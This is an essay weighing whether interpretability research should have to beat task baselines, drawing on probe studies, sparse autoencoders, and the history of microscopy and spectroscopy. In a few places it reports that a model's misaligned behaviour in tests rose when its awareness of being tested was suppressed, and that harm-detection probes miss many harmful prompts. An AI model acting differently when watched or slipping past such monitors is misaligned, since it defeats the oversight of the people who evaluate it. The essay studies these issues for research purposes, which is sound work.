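# Whether Strict Baseline Requirements Stifle Exploratory Interpretability Research

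## What is a baseline, and what do interpretability researchers claim?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers decide how a network learns, but they don't specify what it learns. Training produces billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. They disagree about how to judge the results. Some think a new method should count as progress only if it beats simpler ones at a practical task. Others think the field is too young for that requirement. They disagree partly because researchers use the word "baseline" for two different comparisons, and partly because papers often both describe a network and recommend a tool.

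### The basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers think represents a concept. They often work with directions because, on the standard view, a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, pushing a model's activations along the refusal direction makes the model more likely to decline a request, and pushing them the opposite way makes it less likely to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

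A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

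A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used one to find features that seem to become active only when a model has facts about the person or thing a text mentions. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In the induction circuit, two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together let the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

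*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sorts the field's methods into two approaches. In the first, researchers break a network into parts, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, then guess what each part does and test the guess. In the second, they start from a human concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it, usually with a probe. *Exploratory research*, meaning study without a hypothesis or target task fixed in advance, relies on the first approach, because a probe finds only the property the researcher chose to look for.

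### Would something simpler do the job?

A company that wants to catch harmful prompts before its model answers them could train a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains such probes for four models. For each of a few hundred prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe", Tsatsos records the model's activations at one layer and averages them over the last eight tokens. This gives a vector x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. He then rescales the numbers and fits a linear classifier, which learns a weight vector w and an offset b. A new prompt gets the score w · x + b, and a score above zero means "unsafe".

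The prompts came from XSTest, a collection that deliberately uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, it includes "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program, and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos measured success by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt they had not been trained on.

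The company still has to know what else it could have used. A *task baseline* is a simpler or standard method that the new method should beat on the same practical task. Here, the obvious baseline is to ask the model itself whether the prompt is harmful.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harm probes on seven models. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the collections used in training. The researchers then tested the probes on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training, and asked three of the seven models directly whether the prompts were harmful. The share of HarmBench prompts that each method classified as harmful was as follows.

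| Model | Probe trained on BeaverTailsEval | Probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 29.5% | 7.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 30.5% | 2.0% | 96.5% |

The models also gave the right answer at least 99.8% of the time on two collections of ordinary instructions, so they did not get these scores by calling everything harmful. These particular probes did much worse than asking the models a plain question, and a reader could not have known this from the 98% figure.

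A probe can beat one simple baseline and lose to another, and its margin over the same baseline can change with the prompts. Tsatsos compared the XSTest probes with a classifier that used only the characters of the prompt. The probes did clearly better, as the text classifier's AUC was only 0.73. On prompts from a second collection, OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. For one of the four models, the margin shrank to 0.03.

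A probe that only matches the accuracy of asking the model can still be the better method if computation counts, because the probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas asking takes an extra run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes for detecting conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user did about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with far less computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the best arrangement paired probes with a prompted classifier. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in its Gemini models.

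### Would the analysis find something anyway?

Researchers can check the probe's score by replacing every learned weight in the network with a random number, feeding in the same prompts, and training the probe again on the new activations. The randomized network has learned nothing about harm or English, so if the new probe scores as well as the old one, the old score was no evidence that training had given the model a representation of harm. This check is a *control comparison*, which means running the same analysis where the claimed structure should be absent to see whether it still produces a finding.

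A probe on a random network can score above chance because the network still turns different words into different numbers, and a classifier with labelled examples can learn which numbers go with which label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain responses using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. In the AI version, the experimenters randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe for whether a review was positive or negative still scored above chance.

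That experiment concerned sentiment. A harm probe's accuracy on random weights would depend on how much the harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording, and they differ a great deal in the datasets Wang and colleagues used. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on those prompts, and probes on the first layer of the trained models, where little processing has happened, reached 94% to 98%. Neither test is a random-weight control, but both make it likely that a probe on an untrained network would also score highly on the same prompts.

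A control can also support a finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished test prompts from ordinary user conversations with an AUROC of 0.7 or more. When the experimenters replaced its direction with random ones, in every layer of six models, the AUROC dropped to about 0.5. This rules out the possibility that any direction would have worked. However, this control is easier to pass than the random-weight network, because the random directions were not fitted to anything, while a probe trained on a random network can exploit any differences between the prompts.

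A probe can pass one of these two comparisons and fail the other. If a harm probe works on the trained network, fails on the random one, and catches fewer prompts than a direct question does, it provides evidence about the network, but the company should not buy it. If a probe works equally well on random weights and is the cheapest adequate filter on the market, the company might want it, but its success is not evidence about what the model learned. A text-only classifier can serve in either comparison. It is a task baseline for someone choosing a filter, and it works like a control for someone asking whether the activations hold anything beyond the words of the prompt.

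### Describing a network and selling a tool

The two comparisons correspond to two kinds of claim. A *descriptive finding*, such as the induction circuit, is a claim about what is inside a network or how it works, with no claim that this knowledge helps with a task. A *tool claim* is a claim that a method is useful for detecting, predicting or changing a model's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues make this kind of claim about their probes.

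Researchers often move from describing a model to building a tool within a single project. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it, with harmfulness represented at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token before the reply. They then used this description to build Latent Guard, a monitor meant to catch harmful requests that a model would otherwise answer.

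Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both the description and the tool on 15 models. The description held up, since activations at the end of the instruction were largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse. The tool did not, because on reworded prompts a word-frequency classifier ranked harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Probes that read the activations just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But that gain followed each model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic scoring had missed. Such a monitor is weakest on requests the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones Latent Guard was meant to catch.

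If Zhao and colleagues had published only the description, the word-frequency classifier would have been irrelevant. Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes a similar distinction, holding that a contribution to method must be compared with baselines, while a contribution to understanding must yield non-trivial predictions that hold up when tested. Sharkey and colleagues connect method and understanding more closely, since they define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Barez and colleagues accept scientific curiosity as a reason for the work in its own right, but they also ask whether people could do each safety task "just as well" without interpretability.

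### The strict baseline requirement

The *strict baseline requirement* is the rule that interpretability work must beat task baselines. In its strong form, work counts as progress, or deserves publication or funding, only if it beats a task baseline. In its weak form, the rule applies only when researchers claim their work is useful. Under the strong form, Zhao and colleagues' finding about where models represent harm would not qualify until somebody used it to build a monitor that beat the alternatives. Under the weak form, the finding is judged on its own evidence, and only Latent Guard has to beat a baseline. Neither form requires a control comparison, so a researcher could satisfy even the strong form and still be wrong about the network.

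Most positions between the weak and strong forms involve a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that researchers use to check progress toward a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, nobody can yet test whether a method will expose a future system's hidden goals, but researchers can train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether colleagues who do not know the goal can find it. Google DeepMind asks that even curiosity-driven projects end in a proxy task, and advises researchers to drop a project if they cannot find one. Its definition is broad enough that successfully predicting what an intervention will do can qualify. This standard is stricter than the weak form but looser than the strong one, because a prediction can succeed without beating any rival method.

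The parties disagree mainly about how much of the strong form should apply to exploratory work, and how early. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic wrote an essay defending early-stage research that cannot yet compete on tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to proxy tasks, and it wants the remaining ambitious work to show results on tasks too. Leo Gao argues for continuing to pursue a complete causal understanding of what models compute. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores freely first and considers an objective task a useful final check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for controls and error bars instead of task baselines, and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

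## Why might early-stage research be excused from beating baselines?

The argument for an exemption goes back at least to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which described an attempt to take apart InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was what Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not agreed on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Researchers from deep learning wanted a benchmark that would score how effective a method is, while those from human-computer interaction wanted to test methods on users. Olah and colleagues suggested that the field could also borrow the standards of natural science. Researchers would treat a network somewhat as a biologist treats an organism, and make factual claims about it that others could prove wrong.

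They complained that the usual standards measure whether a method is useful, not whether anyone has learned something true. They suspected that usefulness had become the standard partly because it is so hard to make reliably true claims about how a whole network behaves. It is easier to make such claims about a circuit of a dozen features. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when a researcher edits its weights, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. But even a well-tested claim about a small circuit covers very little of what the network does.

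The main example in "Zoom In" was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. The researchers gave seven lines of evidence. They generated images that excited each neuron as much as possible, and the images showed curves. The photographs that excited each neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle. They tested the neurons on artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights leading into the neurons, and checked which later neurons used the output. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, from their understanding alone, and its units behaved much like the originals. They conceded that the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

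None of the seven tests involves a rival method, and it is hard to see what the rival would be, since nobody was offering curve detectors as a tool. But most of the tests could have counted against the claim. For instance, the drawn images included straight lines and sharp corners, which served as a control, and the neurons did not respond strongly to them. So the 2020 version of the case was for a different standard of evidence, and for curve detectors that standard was not obviously lower. Olah and colleagues had much weaker evidence for another claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and they called that evidence anecdotal.

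### What a single number hides

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn point out more generally that most researchers trained in mature fields with settled measurements, and bring those habits to a field where even the idea of a "feature" is in dispute. They accept quantitative results, but they want qualitative ones, such as a picture of what a neuron responds to, to count too. They also want researchers to keep checking the numbers against the qualitative results.

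The argument begins with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points, with an average x of 9, an average y of 7.5, a correlation of about 0.82 and a best-fitting line of y = 3 + 0.5x. But their plots look very different. The first is a loose scatter around a line, the second is a smooth arch, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with a single point far to the right.

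A score on a practical task is a summary, like Anscombe's statistics. Two harm probes could each catch 90% of harmful prompts but miss quite different ones, and a researcher who had only the scores would not know this, let alone why. However, Anscombe's statistics are all correct, and they are fine for someone who wants the average, though they mislead someone who wants to know the shape of the data. A company choosing between two filters mostly needs only a summary. When it needs more, the answer may be more baselines. The weakness of Wang and colleagues' harm probes came to light only when the researchers tried new prompts and asked the models directly.

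Olah and Jermyn next discuss metrics that do not measure what researchers think they measure. They describe researchers who define a metric, declare that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care, with line plots and error bars. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward form of science. Their example comes from their own company, Anthropic, where researchers had tried tanh regularisation, a change to how they trained sparse autoencoders. The usual training penalty grows in proportion to how active each feature is, whereas a tanh penalty levels off, so it comes closer to counting the active features. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers later inspected the features themselves, they found that the statistics were misleading.

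The episode is good evidence against trusting a convenient internal metric, but weaker evidence against task baselines, because it involved no task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to distrust much the same metrics after its own work on sparse autoencoders, but concluded nearly the opposite, that researchers should test methods on tasks. The team accepts that a task can mislead in the same way. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write out "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a model that lies more carefully. Since neither remedy is safe alone, a researcher who inspects features by eye and also tests the method on a task has two chances to notice the mistake.

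Olah and Jermyn think summary statistics are popular partly because they fit into standard plots, while displaying thousands of features takes custom, often interactive, software. They compare this with early chemistry, when many chemists blew their own glassware. Numbers are also socially easier to defend, because colleagues will accept work in a familiar format as science even if they find other faults with it. Interpretability researchers have reason to want that acceptance, since Olah and colleagues noticed anxiety in 2020 that outsiders did not take the field seriously. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that people in the field were still used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal".

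### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers must first find out which hypotheses are worth considering, and that a single number carries too little information to help with that. Physicists can usually test general relativity against a rival theory of gravity with one measurement on which the two disagree, because they have good reason to think that one of the few available theories is roughly right. Olah and Jermyn say interpretability researchers have no such list. They give the example of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines, who would have missed nuclear physics entirely. That physicist could have compared chemical burning with gravitational contraction and measured everything impeccably, but both explanations were wrong.

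Researchers have to know what the task is before they can run a task baseline, and if they don't yet know what is in the network, they can't know which task their discovery will bear on. This seems to me the strongest reason for not asking for a task baseline at the start.

 

This reason for excusing early-stage research from beating baselines no longer applies once researchers have discovered something. It never applied to controls, which researchers can run without a hypothesis.

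### The signal of structure

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis chosen in advance were false, so a field without hypotheses needs another way to tell a discovery from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Nobody predicted the pattern, but the researcher can reject chance because the pattern is far too complex and detailed to be noise.

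The model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells seen through a microscope, published in the 1660s. A lens flaw can smear an image or add a flare, but it can't produce rows of little chambers. Olah and Jermyn add that cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such a finding. Even if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them, the cells would be just as real.

They give two examples from neural networks. One is DeepDream, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make a network respond more strongly, until the image fills with strange and intricate shapes. The other is the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. These form small grids in which the positive numbers trace a curve, and the curve rotates with the detector's preferred angle.

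Olah and Jermyn also give a case where the test fails. A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. Some methods produce striking, detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the original image. They conclude that when a network and an input interact, researchers have to consider both as possible sources of the structure, and that saliency maps need some other argument or experiment to support them.

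Under this condition, the examples are not equally strong. The curve detector weights are the strongest, because researchers read them directly from the network without using any photographs. Olah and colleagues also reported the pattern for every pair of detectors with similar angles, so the result doesn't depend on one selected pair. DeepDream is somewhat weaker, because the network's architecture and the procedure for adjusting the image might both contribute some structure even if the network had learned nothing, although Olah and Jermyn say the structure can only come from the network. Lists of passages that activate a language model's feature are more like saliency maps, since text has plenty of structure of its own. The probe that worked on a randomised BERT shows how much the input alone can contribute to a result.

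Olah and Jermyn's test, which asks whether a pattern could have come from another source, is the only step in the argument that could excuse work from controls. They favour reading it strictly and say it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. Under that reading the test doesn't excuse work from controls, because ruling out another source often requires a control comparison, in which the researcher removes the suspected source and looks again. A loose reading lets a researcher glance at a pattern and declare it too rich to be an accident, which is how people would have defended the saliency maps. The test also suits only glaring patterns. Olah and Jermyn expect a young field to have many of these and a mature one to have used them up, so the exemption should shrink over time, but they do not say how anyone would know when it no longer applies.

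### Credit before use

A separate argument concerns how long useful results take to arrive. It came up in a discussion of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* laid out the group's programme in 2024, and a commenter with a background in mathematics replied that ARC had built too much on one unproven idea. ARC's side answered, among other things, that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out networks' inner mechanisms, had yielded "very little in the way of beating baselines at downstream tasks".

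The commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* agreed, but thought it was the wrong measure. By that measure, Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops, and Einstein's relativity would have been unproductive until the atomic bomb. The commenter proposed asking instead whether researchers understand more about the inside of AI systems, or have made non-trivial, falsifiable predictions about them. The commenter thought it "too demanding" to require that they "beat black-box methods at useful tasks", meaning methods that don't use the model's internals.

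Even if Darwin and Einstein are fair comparisons, they show only that useless work can be important, and plenty of it never becomes useful. The commenter didn't think otherwise, and still expected evidence from ARC despite wanting to excuse mechanistic interpretability from being useful. They had just compared ARC's programme to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs, arguing that such a sweeping claim needs far more motivation and testing.

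As evidence of interpretability's progress, the commenter had cited strong evidence that features exist in superposition, which roughly means that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units. Another participant replied that this confirmed what people had already predicted without looking inside a model. The participant argued that it would be odd if every neuron did exactly one thing, and that a language model could hardly work if it could represent only as many things as it has dimensions.

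The commenter largely conceded the point and then argued more narrowly that sparse autoencoders find directions that people can interpret more easily than those from principal component analysis, an older technique that picks out the directions along which activations vary most. The objector was not satisfied, since each sparse feature accounts for only a tiny fraction of what a model does. The defence of descriptive work had turned into a comparison with a simpler method, even though nobody was asking for a useful tool. A finding that is supposed to count as progress in understanding still has to improve on something, even if only on what a sensible person would have guessed beforehand.

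### Curiosity and theories of change

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised an objection that applies earlier, when people choose what to work on. Responding to Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks, Ngo was sceptical of asking researchers for a theory of change, an account of how their work will lead to the outcome they want. In what Ngo called a provocative version of the claim, it is nearly impossible to give such an account in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. If that is right, a demand for usefulness steers people away from such projects before there is a paper to review. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion among researchers, made the milder suggestion that a hunch can be reason enough to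 pursue something if the work will be tested against reality to some extent.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental, engineering-like work, broadly defined to include much of academic science. Another reader pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven AI research, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field paused that effort when it turned to deep learning and to metrics that were easier to read. Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. Still, both sides can draw on the example of deep learning, whose researchers competed on benchmarks and advanced very fast but built working systems that nobody understands.

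David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered Google DeepMind with a story about the telescope at a workshop in December 2025 (*In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau 2025). Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau offers as a model of practical work. In 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch spyglass, built his own, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He used it to show Venetian senators ships that they could not see with the naked eye until hours later, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI puts people in a similar position, because they have a second example of intelligence to examine for the first time. He thinks they should ask what thinking is even if there is no practical reason to.

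A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. This makes the example weaker support for exploring without a hypothesis, because Galileo knew of two competing models of the heavens and made an observation relevant to them.

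By Bau's account, the telescope had already beaten a baseline, the naked eye, on a task people cared about. Its accuracy had also been confirmed, because the ships seen through it later arrived and anyone could see that they were real. The story therefore supports letting people point a proven instrument wherever they like. It gives less support to a researcher whose instrument is itself new and untested, as a new interpretability method usually is.

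### Exploring and exploiting

Google DeepMind's team wrote that basic science may well produce the largest discoveries, that the team's own rules might sacrifice some of them, and that some part of the field should ideally work from curiosity alone. Its members disagree about how large that part should be, but they expect curiosity-driven work to be "over-represented relative to its value" because many researchers enjoy it most. They therefore think the next researcher to choose a project should usually choose something more practical. They offer no count of projects to support this expectation, which is a judgement about researchers' tastes and incentives. It could be correct about a large company's safety team and wrong about university departments.

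They see this as a problem of exploring versus exploiting, the trade-off between trying unknown options and making the most of known ones. They say it is harder to tell which ideas are great than to persevere with one that is, so they advise checking after about two weeks whether a direction shows promise. Under their advice, researchers may continue after that if they decide to do so deliberately, and should allow longer in areas where experiments are slower.

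An example with invented numbers shows when this advice would work. Suppose that a hundred exploratory projects would each take 50 weeks, and that one would end in a breakthrough. Finishing them all takes 5,000 weeks. Now suppose that a check after two weeks stops 90% of the hopeless projects, but also has a 50% chance of stopping the good one. The average time per breakthrough falls to about 1,400 weeks, even though half the breakthroughs are lost. If the check can't tell good projects from hopeless ones and stops 90% of both, the average rises to 6,800 weeks.

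Early checks can be well worth having even if they end some excellent projects, but only if they help predict which projects will succeed. Olah, Jermyn and Ngo give reasons to doubt that beating a task baseline early on is strong evidence of later success. This concern applies less to Google DeepMind's version, which accepts a successful prediction as an early sign that a project is promising and lets researchers choose the task after making the discovery.

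Researchers can run a control comparison as soon as they have a finding, even before they know how it might be used. If a claim about what a network learned fails that check, no later application can make it valid, so delaying the check has no benefit.

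## Does the history of science support the comparison with early biology?

Defenders of exploratory interpretability research often compare it to early microscopy, when people described living things long before anyone had a use for the knowledge. The history supports the view that research can be worth doing before it has a use, but it does not support lower standards of evidence, because the scientists who first heard of these discoveries doubted them and made an effort to check them.

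### Little animals in pepper-water

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, made his own single-lens microscopes. In September 1674 he wrote to the Royal Society about creatures in lake water, some of which he judged to be over a thousand times smaller than cheese mites. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, had been publishing almost everything Leeuwenhoek sent. According to Lane (2015), in *The unseen world*, Oldenburg printed only three of the next twelve letters, and none that mentioned the creatures.

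Leeuwenhoek defended himself in October 1676 with a long letter written as a diary. He had caught rain in a new porcelain dish and found nothing alive in it. He compared rain, well water and seawater, carefully cleaned his vessels, checked the samples day after day, and added pepper to some of them. The creatures he saw in the pepper-water were, by his own figures, less than 3 micrometres long, which makes them bacteria.

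The physicist Christiaan Huygens suspected that the tiny animals Leeuwenhoek reported were "illusions of his sight". The Royal Society asked Leeuwenhoek for his method so that others could confirm the observations, but Lane reports that he refused all his life to describe how he used his microscopes. He sent statements from eight witnesses instead. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's web page *1677* lists the witnesses, who included pastors, a notary and a medical student. They reported as many as 20,000 animals in a quantity of water no bigger than a grain of millet.

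The members still wanted to see for themselves. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried first and failed, and Robert Hooke then took over. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* reprints the minutes. On 1 November 1677 Hooke examined plain pump water and found no animals. A week later he used a better microscope and water in which pepper had steeped for two or three days, and again found none. On 15 November he brought pepper-water that had stood for nine or ten days, and nine named members, including Grew and Christopher Wren, saw animals swimming in it. Hooke later supposed that the animals had not yet bred when he looked the second time.

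The Society at once ordered more trials, with rainwater alone, with wheat and barley in place of pepper, and with blood. Some members thought the pepper or the water generated the animals, while Hooke thought they might hatch from eggs in the air. Wren suggested baking the pepper first, which would probably destroy any eggs on it, according to the fuller minutes in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*.

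The Society therefore accepted that the animals existed about three years after Leeuwenhoek first mentioned them. Practical use took far longer. Richard Bradley, a Cambridge botanist who had visited Leeuwenhoek, proposed that tiny airborne "insects" caused plagues (Robertson, 2023, *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*). But surgeons did not act on such an idea until Joseph Lister began killing germs in wounds in the 1860s, nearly two centuries after Leeuwenhoek's first letter.

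The Society asked Leeuwenhoek for his method and wanted somebody else to repeat the observation. If it had instead required him to beat the physicians of 1677 at treating fevers, it would have rejected one of the great discoveries in biology. Biologists later forgot most of his discoveries and made them again about 150 years later. Some of this delay was avoidable. Lane attributes it partly to Leeuwenhoek's secrecy and partly to later microscopists' preference for two-lens instruments, which were easier to use but distorted the image. Other observers had meanwhile reported little men crouching in semen, which damaged the credibility of microscopy in general.

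### Hydrogen's lines and Jupiter's moons

Physics has a cleaner example of a description that came long before its explanation. Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few separate wavelengths, called spectral lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four visible ones. In nanometres, it is

λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Setting n to 3 gives 656.2, the red line, and setting it to 4 gives 486.1, the blue-green one. Balmer could not say why the formula worked. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n², and that it emits light when it drops to a lower energy level. Balmer's lines come from drops to the second level, and the 4 in his formula is 2². Bohr could also calculate the constant from quantities that physicists had already measured, such as the electron's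 charge and mass.

For 28 years, then, physicists had an exact description but no mechanism to explain it. This is probably the best historical case for descriptive work, but Balmer's formula also passed a hard test almost immediately. It closely fitted additional hydrogen lines that astronomers had measured in the ultraviolet light of stars, which Balmer had not used to find the formula. Spectral lines were also useful before anyone could explain them. Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff had been identifying elements by their lines since about 1860, and had discovered caesium and rubidium that way.

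Galileo fits the comparison less well because he had a proven telescope and, as Bau conceded, an open question to pursue. Another of Bau's readers suggested that people grow more curious when they can expect a definite answer, which the telescope offered for the first time.

Galileo's contemporaries checked his observations too. Scholars in Bologna looked through his telescope in April 1610 and could not make out Jupiter's moons, but Jesuit astronomers in Rome and Johannes Kepler had seen them by the end of the year. Galileo also saw that Saturn had an odd shape and concluded that it was three bodies side by side. Huygens worked out in the 1650s that the planet has a ring. Anyone who labels a feature from the examples that activate it also risks describing something real incorrectly.

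### The discipline of exploring

Philosophers of science call this kind of work exploratory experimentation. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) argued that it is typical when scientists have no theory to test and may lack suitable concepts. Many of Steinle's cases come from the study of electricity and magnetism, including work by André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) finds four main features in Steinle's account: experimenters systematically vary the conditions, look for regularities of the form "if this, then that", revise old concepts or form new ones when the regularities require it, and then often reduce the set-up to the conditions necessary for the effect.

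Richard Burian reached a similar account in 1997 by studying the biologist Jean Brachet, who traced where and when nucleic acids such as DNA appear in cells. Beauchemin and Staley's *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* quotes Burian's view that cross-checking matters most, meaning that researchers have several sound techniques they can test against one another. This let Brachet recognise the same substance with a different technique, even while its function was in doubt.

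Under these guidelines, an interpretability researcher who found a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to represent sarcasm would do more than collect sarcastic passages that activate it. The researcher would also vary the prompts, the layer, the dictionary size and the random seed, record when the feature still appeared, and then look for sarcasm with a second method, such as a probe.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that researchers should study complex networks much as life scientists study organisms, and offer the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors as an example to follow. They note that the curve detector researchers had to rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised a fixed set of curved objects instead of curves in general. Tests with artificial images showed that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour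 and whether or not the shape was filled in.

It is less clear how exploration justifies a conclusion. The philosopher Jutta Schickore objected in 2016 that the literature describes what scientists did but does not explain how exploration supports their claims in a way that ordinary accounts of testing miss. Beauchemin and Staley reply that exploration is a context with its own aims, not a separate kind of experiment. Researchers who are exploring have to weigh the risks of error differently and adjust their procedures to match, and they must be able to defend those adjustments against criticism. This partly supports defenders of early-stage work, since a researcher looking for new phenomena may reasonably tolerate more false leads than a company choosing a filter. But the researcher still needs some way to find out which leads are false.

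Exploration can also serve a practical purpose. Elliott's example is research on whether very small manufactured particles are poisonous. The researchers didn't know which properties of the particles might cause harm, so they planned to vary size, shape, surface charge and many other properties. Toxicologists usually expect harm to rise with the mass of a dose, and were surprised to find that surface area could matter more. Elliott considers the objection that this research is too purposeful to count as exploration, and replies that Steinle's experimenters also often knew what effect they were after. Interpretability researchers could likewise choose a specific task, such as explaining why a model deceives its users, without deciding in advance what they expect to find inside the model.

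### Biologists argue about "descriptive" research

Modern biologists have had a similar dispute. In 2008 the journal *Infection and Immunity* said it would not consider "purely descriptive" papers. In *Would Harvey, Sulston, and Darwin Get Funded Today?*, Rajan wrote that the word "descriptive" essentially doomed a proposal in American grant reviews, and pointed out that reviewers could have made the same objection to William Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood.

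Casadevall and Fang (2008), in *Descriptive Science*, defended description as a source of new phenomena and hypotheses, especially early in a field or after a new technology arrives. They also explained that reviewers reasonably want more than correlation. For example, if researchers find that a signalling molecule increases during an infection and infer that it matters, they have only a correlation. If they then block the molecule and see one effect, and increase it and see the opposite, the paper is no longer merely descriptive.

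A year later, in *Mechanistic Science* (2009), Casadevall and Fang argued that there is no sharp line between describing and explaining. A candle explains the light in a room, a flame explains the candle's light, and combustion explains the flame, but each explanation is also a description that needs a deeper explanation. The structure of DNA was a description, and it showed biologists how genes could be copied.

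These reviewers were asking biologists for experiments that establish a cause, not for results that beat an existing treatment, so the dispute gives little support to the strict baseline requirement. It also does not excuse weak evidence. In *Arturo Casadevall Speaks on Curiosity, Resilience, and Scientific Integrity* (Bonomo and Lederman, 2025), Casadevall said that dismissals of work as "descriptive" had upset him, and he also called for more studies that simply repeat earlier ones.

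### N-rays and a microprocessor

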